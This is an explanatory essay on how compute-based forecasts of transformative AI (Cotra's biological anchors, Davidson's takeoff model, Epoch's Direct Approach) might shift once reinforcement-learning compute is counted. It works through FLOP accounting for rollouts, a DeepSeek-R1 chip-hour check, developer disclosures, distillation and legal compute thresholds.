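# Does reinforcement learning compute change the estimated FLOP requirement for transformative AI?

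## How forecasts turn training compute into dates for transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The best-known forecasts of its arrival from the past six years are based on computing power. Forecasters estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative system, then project the year in which some developer could afford that many. When they set up these forecasts, training a language model mostly meant getting it to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. This shift may change the estimated number of operations, and with it the dates.

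The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces compute-based forecasting to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their forecasts on the number of operations per second in a human brain. Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability in all areas) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Speed alone is an incomplete guide because a computer as fast as a brain can do nothing useful until someone has trained it, so forecasts since 2020 try to estimate how much compute the training requires.

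### Operations, parameters and tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication or an addition, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. These totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Two other quantities determine the total. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It reads and writes text in tokens, chunks of about three quarters of an English word each. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how the two combine. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP.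 Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Google's PaLM, a large language model of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because they mostly worked with passages of 1,024 tokens. The rule also applies only to training. A model that is only generating text skips the backward pass and needs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Compute used to run a model rather than adjust it is called inference compute, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of it.

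### One maths problem, two kinds of training

Take a small problem: how many positive whole numbers divide 360? The answer is 24. (360 is 2³ × 3² × 5, and a divisor can contain any of four powers of 2, three powers of 3 and two powers of 5, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 of them.)

This problem may first appear in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Suppose the text includes a textbook page with the solution written out. After the words "so the number of divisors is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next token on the page is "24". If the model gave "24" a probability of 10 per cent, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3. If it gave 50 per cent, the loss would be about 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on this token and every other token on the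 page. The pretraining loss, which some papers report as log-perplexity, is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen before, and a lower value means better prediction.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model gets the problem without the solution and generates its own. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The model might produce eight rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, and a short program compares each final answer with the correct one, 24. If three match and score 1 while the other five score 0, the average score is 3/8. A common method compares each rollout's score with that average. It makes the tokens in the three successful rollouts more probable, with a weight of 5/8, and the tokens in the five failures less probable, with a weight of 3/8. Then the model moves on to another problem. An environment consists of the problem, the setting in which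 the model attempts it, and the program that scores the attempt. For a programming task, the setting might be a folder of code and the scorer a set of tests the code has to pass.

If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute. The program also checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches 24 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound derivation. The feedback is sparse, since 8,000 tokens of rollouts give the model only eight marks of right or wrong, compared with 8,000 correct answers from the same length of textbook. But those marks measure whether the model solved the problem, which is what its users care about, and most of the textbook tokens do not.

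### Why pretraining became the yardstick

Forecasters leaned on pretraining because its loss falls so regularly. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with model size and data chosen well, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and the pattern held across many orders of magnitude. Most later work uses a form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) restates as

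L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because human text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss added by training on too little text (D), so a developer has to increase both to keep improving the model.

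A law like this lets a forecaster fit a curve to cheap runs and predict the loss of a run that nobody can yet afford. It doesn't predict abilities, so somebody still has to decide how low the loss must go before a model can do scientific research. The law also assumes there is enough text to train on, but *Fast and Simplex* describes the shortage of sufficiently high-quality tokens as an emerging bottleneck.

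### Requirement and availability

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) divided the problem of forecasting transformative AI (TAI) into two estimates, and later forecasters have kept this division. The first is the FLOP requirement, the training compute that TAI would need given the algorithms of a stated year. Nobody knows this figure, so forecasters express it as a probability distribution, which may span twenty orders of magnitude. The second is availability, the amount of compute a developer could use in each future year.

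The compute available for a training run depends on how much money developers spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how good the algorithms are. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters treat them as extra compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software, so a physical run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. To measure the gain, researchers compare how much compute an old and a new method need to reach the same result, which can be a pretraining loss or a score on a capability index. Such an index, like Epoch's ECI or Anthropic's internal AECI, combines many benchmarks into one number.

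The supply of physical compute is still growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in October 2026, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Companies also use compute to serve customers and run experiments, so these growth rates don't translate directly into the size of the largest training run.

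To forecast a date, the forecaster draws a compute requirement at random from its distribution, draws growth rates for the components of available compute, and records the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. The forecaster repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which that year is 2035 or earlier is the estimated probability of transformative AI by 2035.

### Three forecasting models

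Cotra bases the estimate on the human brain. Cotra reasons that a brain proves some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, so the amount that went into producing one should help estimate how much is needed to train a comparable model. Cotra counted what went into a brain in six ways, called anchors. The table gives Cotra's weights for the anchors and the median requirements listed in a visual guide to the model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

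| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | Training a brain-scale network, with useful feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with brain-scale computation but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | As for the short version, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
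| Neural network, long | As for the short version, with feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. Cotra then lowered the probability of the smallest compute requirements, because if a training run the size of AlphaStar's could have produced transformative AI, some company would presumably have done it already. AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero and also reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values.

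The neural network and genome anchors, which together carry three quarters of the weight, use a scaling law to estimate how much training data a model of a given size needs. The calculation doesn't include a target for pretraining loss. The three neural network anchors differ in how long a model has to work before it gets a useful training signal. This variable is clearly relevant to RL, and it was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty.

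To project when enough compute would be available, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on one run would eventually level off at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The resulting median date was 2052. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky calls this the best available method but notes that it assumes computing power is the bottleneck. A developer also has to find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the key task, which Karnofsky concedes could be prohibitively difficult. He made this point in passing, but it is close to a description of the work of building RL environments now.

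Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, which has a median of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms, but rebuilt the forecast of how much compute will be available. The target is also slightly different, namely AGI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In Davidson's simulation, AI that can do some of those tasks speeds up research on chips and algorithms and adds to economic output, all of which raises the effective compute of the next training run. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² effective FLOP would be enough for AI to perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ would be enough for all of them. The median date was 2043, ten years earlier than Davidson's figure for Cotra's model. Both models use the same requirement, so the whole difference comes from availability, including the larger sums that Davidson expected developers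 to spend.

Davidson's model treats all algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute, so it can represent a new training method such as RL only as a rise in effective compute. It also has no inputs for data or environments, so a shortage of good RL tasks could not slow AI progress in the simulation.

The third model, Epoch's Direct Approach, depends most heavily on pretraining. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bases its estimate on a test of imitation instead of on the brain. If an expert cannot tell a model's long outputs from those of human professionals, they reason, the model must be at least as competent as the professionals. This test can be converted into a target loss. The gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss E measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a machine wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds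 and wants to be 90 per cent sure needs about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9). If the gap is 0.01 per token, an ideal judge needs around 220 tokens. Real judges need more, and Epoch AI's interactive model, which builds on this method, uses a guess of about 53 times as many, or some 11,700 tokens. That is about the length of two scientific papers.

The Hoffmann scaling law and the 6-FLOP rule then give the compute. With the exponents that Epoch AI used (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens), the gap shrinks so slowly that fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times the compute. The estimate is therefore extremely sensitive to the chosen length. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for the necessary length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone corresponds to a range of about thirteen orders of magnitude in compute.

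Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound. A model can be excellent at Go and still play in a way that no human would, so learning to imitate humans may take more compute than competence requires. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by pulling the distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, so that a requirement seven orders of magnitude above that point became one five orders above it. The size of the correction looks like a judgement call. With this correction and growth rates that Epoch AI raised later in 2023, the default settings gave a median date of 2029, although Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view. RL is an obvious candidate for reaching competence with less compute, since it rewards a correct answer whether or not a human would have written it that way.

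### How much a factor of ten is worth

So far, the bigger errors seem to have been in forecasting how much compute would be available. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared the forecasts with data up to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the forecast rate of about 1.3-fold. Cotra had acknowledged relying mainly on a single study of image recognition for that rate. John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with newer inputs and got a date of around 2030.

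These growth rates determine how far a change in the requirement moves the forecast date. Suppose the largest training run is nine orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Closing the gap takes about 16 years if compute grows 3.6 times a year, and just under nine years if it grows 10.7 times a year. If RL raised the requirement tenfold, the date would be 1.8 years later at the slower rate and about one year later at the faster rate. A tenfold reduction would bring it forward by the same amounts. To move the date by a decade at the faster rate, RL would have to change the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, or change the growth rate. If growth slows, each tenfold change in the requirement moves the date further.

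### Where reinforcement learning enters

RL could affect a forecast of this kind in three places.

Reinforcement learning (RL) could change what people count as training compute. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token describes pretraining, and a total that leaves out the generation of rollouts will understate the compute used to train a model with a lot of RL. This matters more as the fraction of training compute used for RL rises, and that fraction has been growing since late 2024.

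Reinforcement learning could change how much compute transformative AI needs. All three models rely on an assumed rate at which compute improves ability, and in the Direct Approach that rate is based directly on text prediction. If reinforcement learning improves ability at a different rate, the estimated requirement is wrong by that difference.

RL could also change how fast the effective compute available for training grows. If RL is a better algorithm, it counts as algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute and leaves a requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms unchanged. A forecaster could instead say that RL lowers the requirement with today's algorithms, but making both adjustments would count the same gain twice.

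Forecasters disagree about whether RL changes the FLOP requirement mainly because they disagree about how performance grows as developers scale up RL, and how far the gains carry over to tasks the model did not train on. Some hold that the older estimates already allowed for RL, since Cotra's range includes tasks on which a model works for days or months before it gets any feedback. Others expect the requirement to rise, because a right-or-wrong reward carries so little information relative to the number of tokens the model must generate to get it. Others argue that the requirement falls, because RL brings out abilities that a model could otherwise reach only through a far larger pretraining run. Another view is that the recent gains are a one-off, because developers could scale RL up very quickly while it was a small part of their compute, but once it is a large part it can grow only as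 fast as the total. Some researchers would abandon the FLOP requirement, because they think that an AI system's abilities now depend too much on inference compute and the supply of good environments to be predicted from any training total.

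## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning and how it is counted

Each of these views depends on how much compute developers spend on RL. Developers seldom publish that figure, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. They either count the tokens in the rollouts and multiply by the compute used per token, or multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and a guess at the throughput each chip achieved. The two methods can give very different results. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 with an unusually good public record, the token method produced an estimate several times too high.

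### The cost of a rollout

Generating a rollout costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the same as any other use of a finished model. Updating the model on that rollout costs about 6. One might expect 4, since the model has already run forward over these tokens once. But software that generates text quickly doesn't keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, so the trainer runs the forward pass again. Together that makes 8:

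C_RL ≈ 8 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in all the rollouts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token (a design called mixture of experts), and for those N counts only the active parameters.

If a model with 100 billion parameters generates eight rollouts of 1,000 tokens each for the divisor problem, generation takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 8,000, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the update takes 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Pretraining on 8,000 tokens of a textbook would take only 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so RL uses a third more compute per token than pretraining.

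The figure of 8 FLOP per parameter per token applies when the trainer uses every rollout exactly once, which is often not the case. A sensible trainer discards groups of rollouts that provide no learning signal, such as eight failures out of eight, before the update. It then uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated plus 6 for each token kept. A trainer that keeps half its rollouts therefore uses 10 FLOP per parameter for every token it learns from, and one that keeps a tenth uses 26. When a trainer discards rollouts, the figure of 8 overstates the compute if T counts all the tokens generated and understates it if T counts only the tokens kept.

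Many RL methods also run a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and compare the two so that the trained model doesn't drift too far. Running the copy adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Some algorithms need more compute than others, as Patel and AJ (2025) describe in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. An older method called PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict future rewards. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, uses the group's average score instead, as in the divisor example. A critic as large as the main model would add roughly another 6, bringing the total with the reference model to 16. Patel and AJ expect the leading developers to keep using variants of PPO, so the usual 8 may be too low by up to a factor of two for those developers' models.

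Grading takes almost no compute when a short program can compare the answer with 24. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, developers often use another language model to score the attempt against a written rubric. A grader of the same size that processes the whole rollout adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and more if it generates long reasoning before the score.

According to Patel and AJ, most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no AI chips, so they add almost nothing to a FLOP total even when they are expensive to build and operate. But they give the model more tokens to process. For example, a model that reads 50,000 tokens of code to write a 5,000-token fix has to process all 55,000. The formula is also less accurate for long rollouts because it leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text.

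### Why the same FLOP takes more chip-hours in RL

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do per second if it never had to wait. Training always runs below this peak, and RL runs further below it than pretraining does.

Most of the difference comes from generation. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter thousands of times after fetching it from memory. In generation, the model must produce each token before starting the next, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters again each time. The chip therefore spends much of its time moving data rather than doing arithmetic. Running many rollouts in parallel helps, but each one takes up memory, which limits how many will fit.

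Rollouts also end at different times. If 500 finish in ten minutes and a few run for an hour, some chips sit idle unless the developer assigns them other work. Patel and AJ point to similar delays in the environments, where a model may wait for a web page to load or a test to run, and in grading, where the grader is idle until a rollout arrives. Tasks in which the model operates a computer can take several hours.

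To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak and RL 5 to 20 per cent, although their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent for RL. The two RL ranges differ enough to matter. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800 chip, whose peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. On that chip, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours at 25 per cent of peak, 2.8 million at 10 per cent and over 9 million at 3 per cent.

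A developer who reports using equal compute for pretraining and RL could therefore mean equal FLOP or equal chip-hours. If the developer means chip-hours, and pretraining runs at 25 per cent of peak throughput while RL runs at 10 per cent, then RL accounts for 29 per cent of the total FLOP. If RL runs at 3 per cent, it accounts for 11 per cent.

Number formats also make FLOP counts a slightly less accurate measure of chip time. Chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but a FLOP count treats them the same. Nvidia generated rollouts for one of its models in 8-bit arithmetic and did the updates in 16-bit, so each update operation could take about twice as much chip time as a rollout operation, even excluding time the chips spent waiting.

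### Checking the DeepSeek-R1 estimate

DeepSeek made R1 by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3, a model it had already pretrained. Ege Erdil made the usual estimate of the compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and Erdil put the rollouts at about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token that gives

8 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

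Epoch AI repeated the estimate in a later article on how far reasoning training could scale. It put the cost at about $1 million and the compute at about 20 per cent of V3's pretraining, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would be about 17 per cent of the model's total training compute.

DeepSeek has since disclosed its compute use in the expanded, peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version made with RL alone, and the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1, for a total of about 142,000 chip-hours. Preparing example solutions for an intermediate stage took another 5,000 chip-hours.

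The estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations for the two runs is too high. If all 512 chips had run at their full 16-bit peak throughout both runs, they would have done only 5.1 × 10²³. In 8-bit arithmetic the total is barely possible, but the chips would have needed to average more than three quarters of the peak that Denain and Wu use for that format, and there is no evidence that RL comes anywhere near that level.

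The chip-hours give a better estimate. If the chips ran at 5 to 20 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the two runs used between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, about 1 to 3 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. The lower range in Denain and Wu's appendix would make the estimate smaller still.

A second check compares chip-hours, which avoids guessing at utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 cost around $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about 3 million chip-hours. RL used 142,000, or 5 per cent as many. Since RL almost certainly kept the chips less busy, 5 per cent is close to a ceiling on its FLOP relative to pretraining. The dollar estimate for RL was also too high. At Epoch AI's rate of $2 an hour, DeepSeek's hours cost about $294,000, including those spent on the example solutions.

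The 8 FLOP per parameter per token and the 37 billion active parameters are probably close to correct, so the error is probably in the 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's chip-hours imply roughly 85 to 340 billion tokens. Erdil wrote before DeepSeek published those hours, and the 20 per cent figure is no longer a good starting point. Epoch AI used R1 as a rough guide to OpenAI's o1, which has similar benchmark scores, so its estimate for o1 should be lower too.

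### What developers have disclosed

The smallest known case is Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its RL stage lasted 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI estimates from a graph that rollouts averaged about 10,000 tokens, or about 460 million tokens in total. It counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token, rather than 8, and gets 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using 8 gives 5 × 10¹⁹. Both figures are under 0.01 per cent of pretraining compute.

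Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on H100 chips, almost exactly as many hours as DeepSeek used on H800s, which have the same peak speed. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's chips ran at 30 per cent of peak and gets 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the 4 × 10²⁵ that Meta used to train the original base model. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models differ by a factor of four because it counted tokens for DeepSeek and hours for Nvidia. If both ran at 5 to 20 per cent of peak, they used about the same amount of RL compute, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is about twelve times smaller for Nvidia only because Meta's base model took about twelve times as much compute to train.

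For OpenAI's models, only a ratio is available, not an absolute figure. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart of scores on a mathematics competition against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis covered. Epoch AI argues that it must show RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solves around a quarter of the problems, which would be very unlikely for a model with so little training in total. If o1 used about as much RL compute as R1, o3 used between 2.5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about o1, which could be wrong because o1 may well be a larger model than R1.

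Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI converts hundreds of millions of dollars into more than 10²⁶ FLOP, using the price per FLOP that DeepSeek paid for pretraining. If the same chips ran RL at 10 per cent of their peak throughput and cost $2 an hour each, $200 million would buy only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

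In June 2025 Patel and AJ still described developers' spending on RL as small next to what they spent on pretraining.

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 4–5 × 10¹⁹ | Under 0.01% | Token count |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 0.25–1.5 × 10²³ | 0.06–0.4% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 0.25–1 × 10²³ | 1–3% | Chip-hours |
| o3 | Ten times o1's | Unknown | OpenAI's chart |

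These figures are too few and too early to show how fast the RL share has grown. The published hours and token counts all come from the first wave of reasoning models, and the only direct measure of growth is the tenfold increase from o1 to o3.

Leaving RL out of the total would change a forecast fairly little, even if RL's share were much higher. If RL took as much compute as pretraining, a count that omitted it would be too low by a factor of two. Developers would make up that difference in under four months if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and in six to seven months if it grows by a factor of 3.6.

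### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more about its compute than most of its competitors, though not the split between pretraining and RL. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 per cent of research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI systems took about 12 per cent. Both categories span the stages of training, so the 12 per cent could include AI agents running RL experiments as well as agents testing new pretraining methods.

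*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, which includes an unspecified amount for RL, and less than a third went to serving customers.

The most informative disclosure came on December 4, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's pretraining losses (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote in this post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and also an author of the 2020 paper,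 made the same statement on X and added that many of the models had used far less. He then clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of AI models from chip supplies and prices, replied to backslashN that the statement is compatible with a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. Nesov considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for the first version of Fable 5, but this is a guess. Nesov previously estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 models and now uses about a quarter of that, so the outside estimate was too high, as it was for R1.

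An upper limit on a model's total training compute is also an upper limit on its RL compute. If RL takes half of the total and the total is below 10²⁶ FLOP, RL took less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speeds and prices used above, that could still cost more than $250 million. Anthropic may therefore be spending the sums Amodei talked about in 2025 while its models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, although its chips and prices are certainly different from DeepSeek's.

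It is unclear whether the compute total for a training run includes all the RL compute behind the model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, paraphrases Kaplan as arguing that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it, even though the total for a single training run no longer tracks ability well. This groups RL with things outside the run, while McCandlish counts it as part of the run. Kaplan may have been thinking of RL experiments, or of rollouts that one model generates and another learns from. In the second case, the total could omit the compute used to generate those rollouts.

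### What belongs in the total

Data from other models is probably the largest of the disputed items. Before RL, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on worked solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models then needed little RL to reach good scores. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against using them to estimate how much RL compute a frontier model needs. The two models' totals exclude the compute for the RL that taught R1 and o3-mini to reason.

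Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation, and there are at least three ways to count it. One could ignore the source of the data, as with text from the web. One could add the compute that generated the data, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Or one could also count part of the compute that trained the other model, because the data wouldn't exist without it. These methods can give very different totals. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens and Claude had 100 billion active parameters (both numbers are only for illustration), generating the exchanges would have taken about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, far less than training Claude took.

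Whether the FLOP requirement should include the teacher model's training depends on the question. A forecaster estimating when the first transformative system could appear should count all the compute, because the first developer to build one has no stronger model to copy. If the question is how soon others could follow, the forecaster can reasonably leave out the teacher's training. Using a follower's compute to estimate the first developer's requirement would make that requirement look too small.

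Developers also run RL more than once on the same base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero and R1. RL used about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining if both runs are counted, and about 1.4 per cent if only the R1 run is counted. Counting the base model's pretraining in full for every model built on it is right for each model alone, but it counts the same pretraining more than once in a company's total.

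Preparing for a run also takes compute. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include that work in the 198 and 80 hours it reports. Choosing the problems takes compute too. Patel and AJ describe how Alibaba's Qwen team trained the reasoning stage of one model on fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and finding such questions means having a model attempt far more candidates. Those attempts are effectively rollouts, but a count that starts with the first update leaves them out.

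Most forecasts set their compute requirement for one training run, so counting failed and abandoned runs toward the compute of today's models would make those models look closer to the requirement than they are. Epoch AI suggests that developing a reasoning model may take far more compute than the final run if developers have to test many combinations of problems and reward methods in parallel.

### Counting rules in databases and law

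Denain and Wu take most of their figures from Epoch AI's widely used database of AI models. They count the compute used to train each model, in both pretraining and post-training, but exclude compute used for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. When a company releases both a base model and a version built on it, they count the base model's compute only once in the company's total.

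According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both classify a model as a frontier model, and place safety obligations on its developer, once its total training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP.

With a threshold like that, the choice of what to count can decide whether a law applies. A developer might use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a model, 3 × 10²⁵ for RL and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data for it. Denain and Wu's method gives a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, but including the synthetic data would raise it to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over.

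If McCandlish's figure covers everything the law counts, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be below California's compute threshold even with RL included. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

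## The view that earlier estimates already allowed for reinforcement learning

If Cotra's 2020 estimate already covered training by trial and error, the growth of RL since 2024 is no reason to change it. This reading has more support than the model's reputation as an extrapolation from text prediction suggests. In July 2020, Cotra described a customer-service model that would learn to predict web text, then learn from call transcripts, and finally improve through RL on human ratings. For programming, Cotra suggested RL with rewards for code that compiles and passes its tests, which is much like how developers now train coding models.

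The wide spread of the neural network anchors also allows for RL. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra explained that they spread so widely because nobody knows what counts as one data point. It might be a single word for a language model, a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or loss, or an hour spent on a college maths problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. The maths example describes RL on checkable problems, which developers began to scale up more than three years after the interview.

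### The formula

For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimates the requirement as

Training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes, on chips of any speed, to process as much as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times the estimate for a human brain.

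H, the effective horizon length, is the average amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. One such stretch of experience counts as one sample.

P is the number of parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴, and the constants K and α convert it into a number of samples. One of Cotra's examples uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With these values, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples, and the brain-sized model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples.

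If each sample lasts one subjective second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If each lasts 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), the number of samples is the same but each takes a thousand times the compute, so training takes 6.5 × 10³³ FLOP. This thousandfold increase delays the forecast date by about three to five years, depending on how fast effective compute grows.

Cotra considered every value of H from one second to 32 years plausible and divided the range into three cases.

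| Case | Range of H | Midpoint | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 20% | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 15% | 10³⁸ |

These medians come from Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's guide, the source of the earlier table of anchors, lists 10³² for the short case and 10³⁷ for the long one.

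Cotra told Filan that horizons were getting longer. Game-playing agents took account of rewards over about the next seven seconds in 2015, and over the next five to ten minutes by 2020. Cotra therefore expected a plain extrapolation from existing models to underestimate the compute required, and included H to correct for this.

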